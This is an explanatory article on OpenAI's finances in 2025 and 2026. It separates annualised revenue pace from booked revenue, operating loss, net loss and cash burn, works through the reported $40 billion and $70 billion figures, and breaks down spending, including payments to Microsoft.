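# OpenAI's $40 billion revenue pace against its losses and compute commitments

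## What do revenue pace, operating loss and compute commitment each measure?

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, a chatbot released in November 2022. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, quoted by Constellation Research, that the company sells subscriptions to consumers and teams, offers a free version of ChatGPT with advertising and shopping, and charges other companies by use for access from their software. OpenAI also sells a coding tool, Codex. It has more than 100 million paying users, and consumers and businesses each bring in about half of its revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese finance site's summary of Bloomberg reporting.

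All of these products need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers using huge amounts of text, and it can occupy thousands of chips for months. Every reply to a customer then runs the model again, so the cost of serving customers rises with use, whereas one more user of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing. Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* gives Friar's figures for OpenAI's compute, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Friar argues that revenue follows compute. The two did grow at about the same rate, but that doesn't show that compute drives revenue, because a company with more customers also has to rent more chips.

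In August 2026 news outlets reported that OpenAI was taking in revenue at a pace of more than $40 billion a year. It was also losing more than it earned, and it had plans and contracts to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. Press coverage often reports these amounts together, but they cover different lengths of time, and some of the money may never be paid.

### Revenue

Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a finished period, such as a quarter or a year. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a year, typically the latest month multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). For a fast-growing company, this pace is much higher than its revenue in any year so far.

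Take an invented company that sells $1 million of software in January and 10% more in each month after that.

| Month | Sales in the month ($m) | Annualised revenue ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | 1.00 | 12.0 |
| April | 1.33 | 16.0 |
| July | 1.77 | 21.3 |
| October | 2.36 | 28.3 |
| December | 2.85 | 34.2 |

Its twelve months of sales add up to $21.4 million. In December it can truthfully announce annualised revenue of $34.2 million, which is 60% more. It will book $34.2 million next year only if sales stay at December's level. If they keep growing by 10% a month, it will book about $67 million, and if customers leave, it will book less than $34.2 million.

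OpenAI's 2025 looked much like this. Friar put its annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, which is growth of a little over 10% a month if the figures are a year apart. Its booked revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to the audited accounts that the technology writer Ed Zitron described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The 2025 pace was therefore at least 53% above the year's booked revenue.

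Annualised revenue has no official definition and is not a measure under GAAP, the accounting rules that American companies follow. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that some companies annualise recent bookings (customer orders) instead of recent revenue.

Reported revenue also depends on how a company counts sales through partners. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross counting. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is called net counting. If the provider keeps $20, Anthropic would show revenue of $100 and OpenAI would show $80, though both would have $80 left. Both methods comply with GAAP. The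 choice of method doesn't change the loss in dollars, but gross counting makes revenue look bigger and the loss per dollar of revenue look smaller.

### Losses and cash

A company's accounts subtract costs from revenue in stages, starting with the direct cost of serving customers. The share of revenue left after this first stage is the gross margin. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and direct costs of $7.5 billion, so its gross margin was about 43%.

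Research, marketing and administration costs come next. An operating loss is the amount by which all the costs of running the business exceed revenue, leaving out interest, tax and one-off financial items. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, so its operating loss was $20.92 billion.

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss leaves out stock-based compensation, the pay that staff receive as shares. In the third quarter of 2026, the adjusted loss was $10.9 billion and stock-based compensation was another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's account. If OpenAI left out nothing else, its full operating loss was about $13.5 billion. Such adjustments can turn a loss into a profit. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million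 in the same quarter but an adjusted operating margin of 15%.

Net loss includes every item in the accounts, even accounting charges unrelated to daily business. In 2025, investors held rights that they could convert into OpenAI shares, and as those rights became more valuable, accounting rules required OpenAI to record the increase as a loss. Zitron puts this charge at $41.55 billion and connects it with OpenAI's conversion from a non-profit to a for-profit company. With that charge, the net loss was $60.35 billion. The accounts assigned $21.82 billion of it to other holders of interests in the business, which left $38.53 billion for OpenAI itself. Zitron wrote that the meaning of a similar line in the 2024 accounts was unclear. 2025 therefore has three correct loss figures, which are the operating loss of $20.9 billion, the total net loss of $60.4 billion and OpenAI's own share of the net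 loss, $38.5 billion. The operating loss is the best of the three for judging whether the business covers its costs.

Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends in a period than its business brings in. It can be smaller than the operating loss, because paying staff in shares uses no cash at the time and some bills that arrive in one year are due in the next. OpenAI, for example, owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025. Cash burn can also be larger than the operating loss, because a company that pays $12 million today for servers with a four-year life spends the cash at once but records the cost at $3 million a year.

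Operating loss is easy to confuse with cash burn. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by capefearadvisors, divides OpenAI's cash at the end of 2025, about $25 billion, by its operating loss and gets roughly one year of runway (the time before the money runs out). That is right only if the operating loss and cash burn were about equal.

### Compute plans and compute commitments

A compute commitment is a signed agreement to buy or rent compute over several years. Planned compute spending is what OpenAI tells investors it expects to spend on compute by a given year, whether or not the spending is under contract, and management can change the plan at any time.

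A signed agreement can commit a company to much less than its headline total. For example, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX became public through SpaceX's stock market filing in May 2026. According to inter.capital's summary, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, up to $45 billion in all, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice. A newspaper could fairly report a $45 billion deal, but at any moment Anthropic is committed to only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion.

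Friar has similarly said that OpenAI commits its spending in tranches against "real demand signals", as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI's 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise*. Whether the contracts give OpenAI that much freedom depends on their terms, which vary by supplier.

### Which figures can be compared

Suppose the invented company had an operating loss of $6 million in its last quarter and has just signed a five-year compute contract worth $150 million. It would be meaningless to subtract both amounts from its revenue pace of $34.2 million and report a shortfall of about $122 million, because the three figures cover different periods: the pace covers the next twelve months, the loss covers the last three months, and the contract covers the next five years.

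Adding these figures together would count some amounts twice, even if they were all put on a yearly basis. An operating loss is costs minus revenue, so it already includes both the revenue and the cost of compute used during the period. Of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025, $17.2 billion went to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute at the time. Anyone who adds the full value of a compute contract to past losses has to subtract any part of the contract already included in those losses.

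There are three comparisons that do work.

Operating loss is the amount by which a company's operating costs exceed its revenue in the same period, and it is the usual test of whether a business pays for itself. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI booked $10 billion of revenue and had $20.9 billion of costs before stock-based compensation.

Cash burn is the amount by which cash going out exceeds cash coming in. Together with the cash in hand, it shows how long a company has before it must raise more. A company can make losses for many years if investors and lenders keep supplying money, and it can fail in a profitable year if it lacks the cash for a large payment when it is due.

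The last comparison is between a year's revenue and the compute bill due that year. It matters most for OpenAI's long contracts, and it is the hardest to make, because it needs a payment schedule and most press reports give only a total. Dividing the total by the number of years is a poor substitute. The invented company's contract averages $30 million a year, but suppose the payments rise as new data centres open, from $10 million in the first year to $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and then $50 million. If sales stayed at December's level, annual revenue of $34.2 million would exceed the average payment, but it would cover the actual compute bill only in the first three years and fall short in the fourth and fifth. Even in those first three years, the company would have to pay its staff and all its other bills from what was left.

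### How good the evidence is

The best source for all of this would be a prospectus, which a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In the United States, it forms part of a filing called an S-1 and contains audited accounts, a cash flow statement and a description of major contracts. OpenAI has drafted one but has not published it. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had "recently submitted" the draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, but gave no exact date. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a company's finances before investors see them, as Wheatley (2026) explains in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*.

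OpenAI has since delayed its listing. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). On 1 December *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. As of 5 December 2026 OpenAI had not published a prospectus. Anthropic submitted its own filing confidentially on 1 June and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, so outsiders can now look up figures for Anthropic that they have to piece together for OpenAI.

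Without a prospectus, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 are the strongest evidence on its revenue and losses. They include the costs that adjusted figures leave out. Zitron, who published excerpts from the accounts, is an open critic of the company, but the Financial Times verified the documents independently, as Tolomia (2026) also reports in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*. The accounts stop at December 2025, and OpenAI's annualised revenue has more than doubled since then. The public also has only the lines Zitron chose to print, without the full notes that would explain them.

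A supplier's filing is usually the best evidence for the terms of a compute contract. Several of OpenAI's suppliers, including Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and AMD, are publicly traded, and the law punishes such companies for misleading investors. But a supplier reports its own side of a deal and may group OpenAI with other customers.

Documents that OpenAI gives its investors are more recent than its audited accounts but less reliable. Outside auditors may not have checked them, and OpenAI chooses which measures to include. Their figures can also mislead when the press reports them without saying how they were calculated. In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Mills later explained that this figure used gross counting because it came from information for investors who wanted a comparison with Anthropic. On OpenAI's usual basis,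 the pace was $50 billion.

OpenAI's executives also give figures in public. In an April interview with the Associated Press, which Fortune (2026) carried, Friar said the company already measured revenue as a listed company would have to. The claim carries some weight because she made it on the record, but executives choose what they disclose. Friar's January figures covered annualised revenue and gigawatts, so they are good evidence of growth but of little use for assessing losses.

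Reports from anonymous sources are the weakest evidence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, bases its main figure on one unnamed person, and OpenAI declined to comment. The Information and the Wall Street Journal published the same revenue figure, but OpenAI had given its results to investors that same day, 10 November, and all three reports probably draw on what it told them. The figures are consistent with each other, since a loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion gives the margin of minus 109% in the documents that the Journal saw. This rules out a copying error, but the loss could still depend on which costs were counted. Details also change when other outlets summarise a story. Bloomberg's source described revenue as nearly three times its level a year earlier, while 金融界's summary gives 2.6 times, which on a $10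 billion quarter changes the year-earlier figure by about half a billion dollars.

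## What did the $40 billion figure count, and how much has OpenAI earned in 2026?

The $40 billion figure comes from a Bloomberg story of 13 August 2026. Anonymous sources familiar with OpenAI's performance told Bloomberg that annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, roughly double the pace at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. Bloomberg attributed part of the growth to coding software, subscriptions and a new advertising business.

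The 2025 half of that comparison is more reliable because it is based on Friar's own public figure. 鲍 points out this source in *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元*, a Chinese account of the same Bloomberg story.

Bloomberg also reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, told staff in an internal announcement about a new hire that the pace had risen more than 20% in July alone. Two weeks before the story, Friar had told a meeting of all staff that July added more annualised revenue than the whole second quarter, according to a partial transcript obtained by CNBC and relayed by 赵 in *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度*. Both executives described a sharp acceleration in July, but they were addressing employees, whom they had reason to encourage, and neither gave an amount in dollars. One month is also a poor guide to a year, since growth of 20% a month would multiply revenue almost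 ninefold in twelve months.

Neither PYMNTS nor 鲍 says on what day OpenAI measured the pace or whether the figure counted partner sales net or gross.

### Revenue booked in the first nine months

OpenAI gives its investors quarterly results, and reporters have obtained the main numbers each time. The numbers for the first two quarters come from the Wall Street Journal, as cited by Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*. The third-quarter numbers come from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. No auditor's report on any of the three quarters is public.

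| Quarter of 2026 | Booked revenue ($bn) | Growth on previous quarter | Booked revenue times four ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5.7 | not reported | 22.8 |
| Second | 6.7 | 18% | 26.8 |
| Third | about 10.0 | 49% | 40.0 |
| Nine months | about 22.4 | | |

OpenAI booked $12.4 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as the $13.07 billion it booked in all of 2025. By 13 August, when Bloomberg reported a pace of more than $40 billion, OpenAI had probably booked about $4 billion more, bringing its 2026 revenue to about $16 billion.

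OpenAI will almost certainly not earn $40 billion in calendar year 2026. That would take $17.6 billion in the fourth quarter, an average annualized pace of about $70 billion, and the latest reported pace is $50 billion. The $40 billion figure was also an annualized pace, and treating it as 2026 revenue overstates the year by several billion dollars.

Five days after Bloomberg's story, the Journal reported second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion. That is an annual pace of $26.8 billion, more than $13 billion below Bloomberg's number, but it is an average over April, May and June and so excludes July's jump. Wheatley adds that OpenAI had privately told investors, without giving numbers, that growth had sped up since it launched new models in July. The third-quarter results later supported this claim. Revenue for the quarter was $10 billion, an average annual pace of $40 billion, which is almost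 exactly what Bloomberg's sources had described halfway through the quarter.

### How OpenAI calculates its pace

Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that companies can annualise the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI declined to tell her which method it uses. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes without giving a source that OpenAI takes the money from active subscriptions over a period such as a month or a quarter, and adds a projection of a year's usage based on recent data.

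The usage part is less reliable than the subscription part. Suppose a company has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and other customers who spent $10 million on usage last week. Its annual pace is $760 million, with $240 million from subscriptions and $520 million from usage. If usage customers spend only $7 million the following week, the pace drops by $156 million, even though no one has cancelled.

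When sales are climbing, an annualised figure also depends heavily on the length of the period it is based on. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with roughly $50 billion of annualised revenue, Dina reports. Annualising the whole third quarter gives $40 billion. The figures differ because OpenAI was selling much more in September than in July.

Comparing the paces OpenAI reported with the revenue it later booked can show whether its method has overstated the pace. The average pace was $22.8 billion in the first quarter and $26.8 billion in the second. If each average is a fair estimate for the middle of its quarter, the pace rose by $4 billion between mid-February and mid-May. At a steady increase of $4 billion a quarter, it would have been about $20.8 billion at the end of December, $24.8 billion at the end of March and $28.8 billion at the end of June.

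The reported figures are very close to this. Friar put the pace at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, and The Information reported in March that it had passed $25 billion, according to 赵. So in early 2026, at least, OpenAI's annualised revenue was a fair measure of what it was booking.

### The $70 billion figure

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 29 September, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion. Mills's sources, whom she described as familiar with the financials, said the pace had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter and that revenue from businesses had more than doubled. Bloomberg's story had appeared about six weeks earlier, so comparing the two figures would suggest that OpenAI had added almost $30 billion of annualised revenue in that time.

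That conclusion was wrong. In the second week of October, the Financial Times reported that the pace had been nearing $50 billion in September. Dina (2026) compares that figure with the earlier one in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*. On 8 October, Mills corrected her report, saying that the $70 billion included partner sales counted gross, which is how Anthropic counts them.

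Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Mills consulted, said the choice between net and gross counting depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. A company that sells to the customer itself, using the cloud provider as a sales channel, has a case for recording the full price. If the cloud provider is the seller and pays to use the model, the model's maker has a case for recording only that payment.

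If gross counting is the only difference between the two September figures, partners were keeping about $20 billion a year. That would be at least 29% of partner sales, even if OpenAI had sold everything through partners. A 20% share would imply $100 billion of partner sales, which is more than OpenAI's entire gross figure.

Partners probably keep an even larger share of their sales. Consumers bring in about half of OpenAI's revenue, or some $25 billion of the $50 billion pace. If they all buy directly from OpenAI, partner sales can't exceed the remaining $45 billion of the gross figure, so the $20 billion that partners retain is at least 44% of their sales. The share could be much larger. If partner sales were only $25 billion, partners would keep 80% and OpenAI would receive $5 billion.

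OpenAI never receives that $20 billion, so it can't use the money to pay for staff or compute. The September figure to compare with its bills is therefore $50 billion. The gross figure is useful for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, which booked $16.96 billion in the third quarter against OpenAI's $10 billion. OpenAI's gross pace reached almost $70 billion after growing more than 70%, which implies that it was about $41 billion at the start of July. If it rose evenly from there, OpenAI's gross revenue for the quarter was about $14 billion. Different accounting would then explain roughly $4 billion of the $7 billion difference between the two companies, and Anthropic would still be ahead.

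In the same week as the correction, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected a revenue pace of $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Dina. This second $70 billion figure is almost certainly net, since OpenAI had nearly reached $70 billion on a gross basis by September. The two figures circulated within two weeks of each other.

### Which basis did the August figure use?

Given the September confusion, Bloomberg's sources may also have given a gross figure in August. If so, part of the doubling since December came from a change in how revenue was counted.

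The table gives an estimate of the pace on 13 August under each method, assuming that it rose by an equal amount each month from the end of June to the end of September. On the net basis, the pace rose from about $29 billion, taken from the line through booked revenue, to $50 billion over that period. On the gross basis, it rose from about $41 billion to about $70 billion.

| Date in 2026 | Net pace ($bn) | Gross pace ($bn) |
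| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 June | 29 | 41 |
| 31 July | 36 | 51 |
| 13 August | 39 | 55 |
| 30 September | 50 | 70 |

The figures in the net column fit the other evidence well. They imply third-quarter revenue of $9.9 billion, and OpenAI reported about $10 billion. They show the pace rising by about 25% in July, in line with Brockman's "more than 20%". They also show July adding $7 billion of annualised revenue, compared with $4 billion in the whole second quarter, as Friar told staff. The two June estimates come from unrelated sources, yet the gross figure is about 1.4 times the net figure at both ends of the quarter, which is a reason to trust both estimates.

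The net estimate for 13 August is $39 billion, close to Bloomberg's "more than $40 billion". Slightly faster growth in July and August than in September could easily explain the difference. The gross estimate is $55 billion, which a source is unlikely to have described as "more than $40 billion". Brockman's percentage doesn't help us choose between the methods, because both columns show growth of more than 20% in July.

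The August figure was therefore probably net, and the doubling since December was probably real. But the arithmetic doesn't exclude the possibility that the sources passed on an old gross figure, since the gross pace at the end of June was about $41 billion, also above $40 billion. A similar number was already in circulation, since 赵 cites an estimate of $42 billion for the end of June without naming who made it. If the sources did pass on a gross figure, OpenAI's net pace had risen only about 40% in the first half of the year, and Bloomberg compared a gross figure with a net one. This seems less likely, because the sources would have had to use a six-week-old number when OpenAI's own executives were talking about July. Only OpenAI or Bloomberg's sources could confirm whether the figure was gross or net.

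The $42 billion estimate also led to a much larger error. 赵 reports a calculation that subtracts the spring pace of $25 billion from it, which gives a second-quarter increase of $17 billion. Friar had said that July's increase beat the whole quarter's, so the calculation adds about another $17 billion and reaches nearly $60 billion by the end of July. But the $25 billion was net, as the booked revenue shows, while the $42 billion appears to be gross. On a consistent basis, the pace at the end of July was about $36 billion net or $51 billion gross.

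### The pace since September and revenue for the full year

OpenAI's revenue pace has since stopped rising, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini summarises. It was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below what the company had expected internally. The Journal's anonymous sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Landymore writes that the projections are declining, but the figure he reports is flat.

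The reported shortfall is consistent with Bloomberg's account of the year-end target. If $50 billion fell 20% short, OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion by the end of November. A steady climb from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would have passed $63 billion by then. To hit the $70 billion target, the pace would have to rise by 40% in December.

OpenAI said in response to the report that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. Neither statement contradicts the Journal. The third quarter ended on 30 September, before the two flat months began, and if advertising is still small, it could grow quickly without adding much to total revenue.

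The range for OpenAI's 2026 revenue is narrow because nine months are already booked and a pace has been reported for the end of November. The estimates below start from the $22.4 billion booked so far and use net counting. They assume that each month's revenue is one-twelfth of the annualized pace, which was accurate to within about 2% in the third quarter.

| Assumption for the fourth quarter | Fourth-quarter revenue ($bn) | Revenue for 2026 ($bn) |
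| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace stays at $50bn | 12.5 | 34.9 |
| Pace stays at $50bn through November, then climbs to $70bn during December | 13.3 | 35.7 |
| Pace climbs steadily from $50bn to $70bn, as OpenAI had hoped | 15.0 | 37.4 |

About $35 billion is now a better estimate of OpenAI's 2026 revenue than $37 billion, which was reasonable before the Journal's report. OpenAI itself forecasts $35 billion, according to The Information's reporting in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), and the Financial Times reported that investors had received the same forecast. 财联社's *OpenAI“烧钱”猛如虎* (2026), a Chinese newswire report, puts the implied fourth-quarter revenue at nearly $13 billion. Subtracting the rounded quarterly figures from $35 billion gives $12.6 billion, so OpenAI's forecast assumes the revenue pace will barely grow before the end of the year.

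According to 财联社, $35 billion is also about 16% more than OpenAI had previously forecast, which puts the earlier forecast at about $30 billion. OpenAI is likely to beat that forecast for the year's revenue but miss its October target for the year-end pace. Both can happen because the strong third quarter raised revenue for the year before growth stalled.

The fourth-quarter results may look healthier than the business is. Revenue of $12.5 billion would be 25% more than in the third quarter even if the pace had not changed since September, because the third quarter includes the lower sales of July and August. The stall would first show in the results for the first quarter of 2027, when a pace still at $50 billion would again produce $12.5 billion. Missing the target costs OpenAI only about $2.5 billion of revenue in 2026, but unless sales jump in December, it will start 2027 with a pace $20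 billion lower than it had planned.

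## How much does OpenAI lose, and where does the money go?

OpenAI's operating loss grew from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion in 2025, even though revenue beat the company's target. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion, against a target of $10 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Costs rose by more than twice as many dollars as revenue, from $12.48 billion to about $34 billion. All of these figures except the revenue target come from the audited accounts that Zitron obtained.

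### Why the net loss was almost twice the operating loss

The same accounts show a net loss of $38.53 billion. The table gives the steps between the two figures. The amount for interest and other items is calculated as the remainder needed to make Zitron's other figures add up.

| Step in the 2025 accounts | $bn |
| --- | --- |
| Operating loss | 20.92 |
| Rise in the value of investors' conversion rights and warrants | +41.55 |
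| Interest and other items | −2.12 |
| Total net loss | 60.35 |
| Part belonging to other members of the business | −17.87 |
| Part belonging to holders of redeemable interests | −3.95 |
| OpenAI's own net loss | 38.53 |

The $41.55 billion is a change in what OpenAI owed its investors on paper. This debt grows when investors value the company more highly, and OpenAI reports the increase as part of its net loss. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a right that converts into shares. OpenAI records that right as a $100 million debt. If a later funding round makes the same shares worth $300 million, the debt becomes $300 million and OpenAI records a $200 million loss, though no money has left the company. Warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, can work the same way.

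The two deductions near the bottom of the table don't reduce anyone's costs either. A parent company includes all of a subsidiary's revenue and costs in its accounts, even if outsiders own part of it, and then assigns them their share of the result. If a parent owns 60% of a business that loses $10 million, the accounts show the full $10 million loss and then assign $4 million of it to the other owners.

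OpenAI's operations lost $20.9 billion in 2025. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) describes a large part of the net loss as a one-time adjustment and presents the loss without it, about $8 billion, as a better guide to the underlying operations. That figure is much too low. 199IT's *OpenAI 2025年营收130亿美元 净亏390亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the accounts, attributes about $30 billion of the $38.5 billion net loss to the restructuring, and subtracting that does leave a little over $8 billion. But the $38.5 billion already excludes the other owners' share of the losses, so the subtraction removes some of the cost of running the business as well as the paper charge.

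The same kind of revaluation also accounted for about $12.4 billion of OpenAI's net loss of more than $21.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to 龙 in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting.

### What OpenAI spent $34 billion on

| Cost ($bn) | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 | Microsoft's part in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
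| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5 | 10.59 |
| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8 | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2 | 0.53 |
| Administration | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| Total | 12.48 | 34.0 | 2.7 | 17.2 |

Research and development cost $19.18 billion, which was 56% of OpenAI's spending and more than it earned from all its customers. Of that, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. Zitron thinks this was most likely the cost of training models. That is a reasonable inference, since Microsoft mainly sells OpenAI computing, but research compute also includes experiments and test runs that never lead to a product. The remaining $8.6 billion presumably went to researchers' pay, including shares, and to compute from other suppliers.

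Serving customers cost $7.5 billion, and Microsoft received about four-fifths of it. This is mostly the cost of running finished models to answer users.

Sales and marketing spending grew fastest, to more than five times its 2024 level. Less than a tenth of it, $527 million, went to Microsoft. Some software companies record the cost of free users as marketing because those users may later pay. If OpenAI did this on a large scale, the Microsoft figure would probably be much higher, so most of the compute for free users is probably included in the cost of serving customers.

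### Payments to Microsoft and its share of revenue

Microsoft accounted for half of OpenAI's costs in 2025, and its income from OpenAI has risen steeply since. Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft's annual filing shows $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. In the next three months Microsoft recorded $10 billion, about 11% of its total revenue. Bishop (2026) notes in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than it made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices.

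OpenAI's revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion, roughly the same as its bill from Microsoft. Its total costs, including stock-based compensation, were about $23.5 billion. If the two companies recorded their dealings at the same time, Microsoft accounted for about 43% of those costs, down from 51% in 2025, even though OpenAI is paying Microsoft more.

OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue on top of what it pays for compute. Under the current terms, announced on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026), it will keep paying the same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how its technology progresses. The previous terms tied the payments to artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI gave up little by agreeing to this, since Microsoft paid it $303 million for all purposes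 in 2025, about 2% of OpenAI's revenue.

OpenAI's announcement didn't disclose the percentage of revenue it shares with Microsoft or the cap on that share. Quartz (2026) reports that a source told CNBC the rate is 20%. The Information reported a cap of $38 billion and estimated savings for OpenAI of $97 billion through 2030, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*.

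Most of that saving depends on growth that hasn't happened yet. Without the $38 billion cap, OpenAI would have paid $97 billion more, for a total of $135 billion, which at 20% requires $675 billion of revenue. If revenue stayed at its recent pace of $50 billion a year, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $10 billion a year. Counting from the April agreement, payments would reach the cap in spring 2030, and the saving would be about $7 billion. The cap would therefore save OpenAI a lot of money if its revenue grows as much as it hopes, but it does almost nothing to reduce current losses.

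The revenue share also affects how profitable OpenAI's services look. At 20% of all revenue, it would have been about $2.6 billion in 2025. The Microsoft charges that OpenAI records under marketing and administration are much too small to include that amount, so OpenAI probably records the share as a cost of serving customers. It could also deduct the share before reporting revenue, or count it as research, though that would be odd.

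### Operating losses in 2026

The Wall Street Journal has reported two sets of quarterly losses for OpenAI, using different measures. In August it reported that OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second. Those figures include stock-based compensation, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026). In November the Journal reported adjusted operating losses, which exclude stock-based compensation, of $10.1 billion for the second quarter and $10.9 billion for the third.

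The $9.3 billion first-quarter figure has been independently confirmed to include more than $2.3 billion of stock-based compensation, so all three quarters can be shown both with and without it.

| Quarter of 2026 | Operating loss ($bn) | Stock-based compensation ($bn) | Adjusted operating loss ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 9.3 | 2.3 | about 7.0 |
| Second | 12.3 | about 2.2 | 10.1 |
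| Third | about 13.5 | 2.6 | 10.9 |
| Nine months | about 35.1 | about 7.1 | about 28.0 |

The figures marked "about" are sums or differences of reported figures, and they assume that stock-based compensation is the only cost OpenAI leaves out. The second quarter supports this assumption, because the two losses reported for that quarter differ by $2.2 billion, close to the stock-based compensation reported for the quarters before and after. Another large exclusion would have made the difference bigger.

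OpenAI's loss rose from the second quarter to the third, by about $1.2 billion including stock-based compensation and by $0.8 billion excluding it. The second quarter's $12.3 billion loss includes that compensation and the third quarter's $10.9 billion excludes it, so comparing the two figures wrongly suggests a $1.4 billion fall. Over nine months the operating loss was about $35 billion, two-thirds more than in the whole of 2025.

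The adjusted loss is closer to the cash OpenAI needs, since it leaves out what the company pays employees in shares. But employees accept those shares in place of salary, and OpenAI would have to pay many of them more cash if it stopped granting shares. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because each new share reduces their stake in the company. The full operating loss is therefore the better measure of whether the business covers its costs.

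### Why OpenAI burns less cash than it loses

Press reports have put OpenAI's cash burn in 2025 at about $8.5 billion, roughly two-fifths of its operating loss. OpenAI has not published a cash flow statement that would confirm this. (The figure has nothing to do with TechSpot's loss of about $8 billion, which comes from subtracting paper charges.)

OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026). That puts the first quarter of 2025 at about $1.2 billion. If cash burn rose by equal steps between those two quarters, the total for 2025 was about $8.6 billion. Actual spending was surely less regular, but this rough check suggests that the reported $8.5 billion is at least plausible.

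If it is right, about $12.4 billion of the 2025 operating loss didn't use cash that year. Stock-based compensation probably explains around half of that. It more than doubled between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when it reached $2.3 billion. If it rose steadily, the total for 2025 was about $6 billion.

Unpaid bills explain some of the rest. OpenAI owed Microsoft about $3.7 billion at the end of 2025, but only the increase in unpaid bills during the year reduces cash burn, and OpenAI presumably owed Microsoft something at the start of the year too. Annual subscriptions paid in advance also reduce cash burn, because OpenAI receives the cash before it can count it all as revenue.

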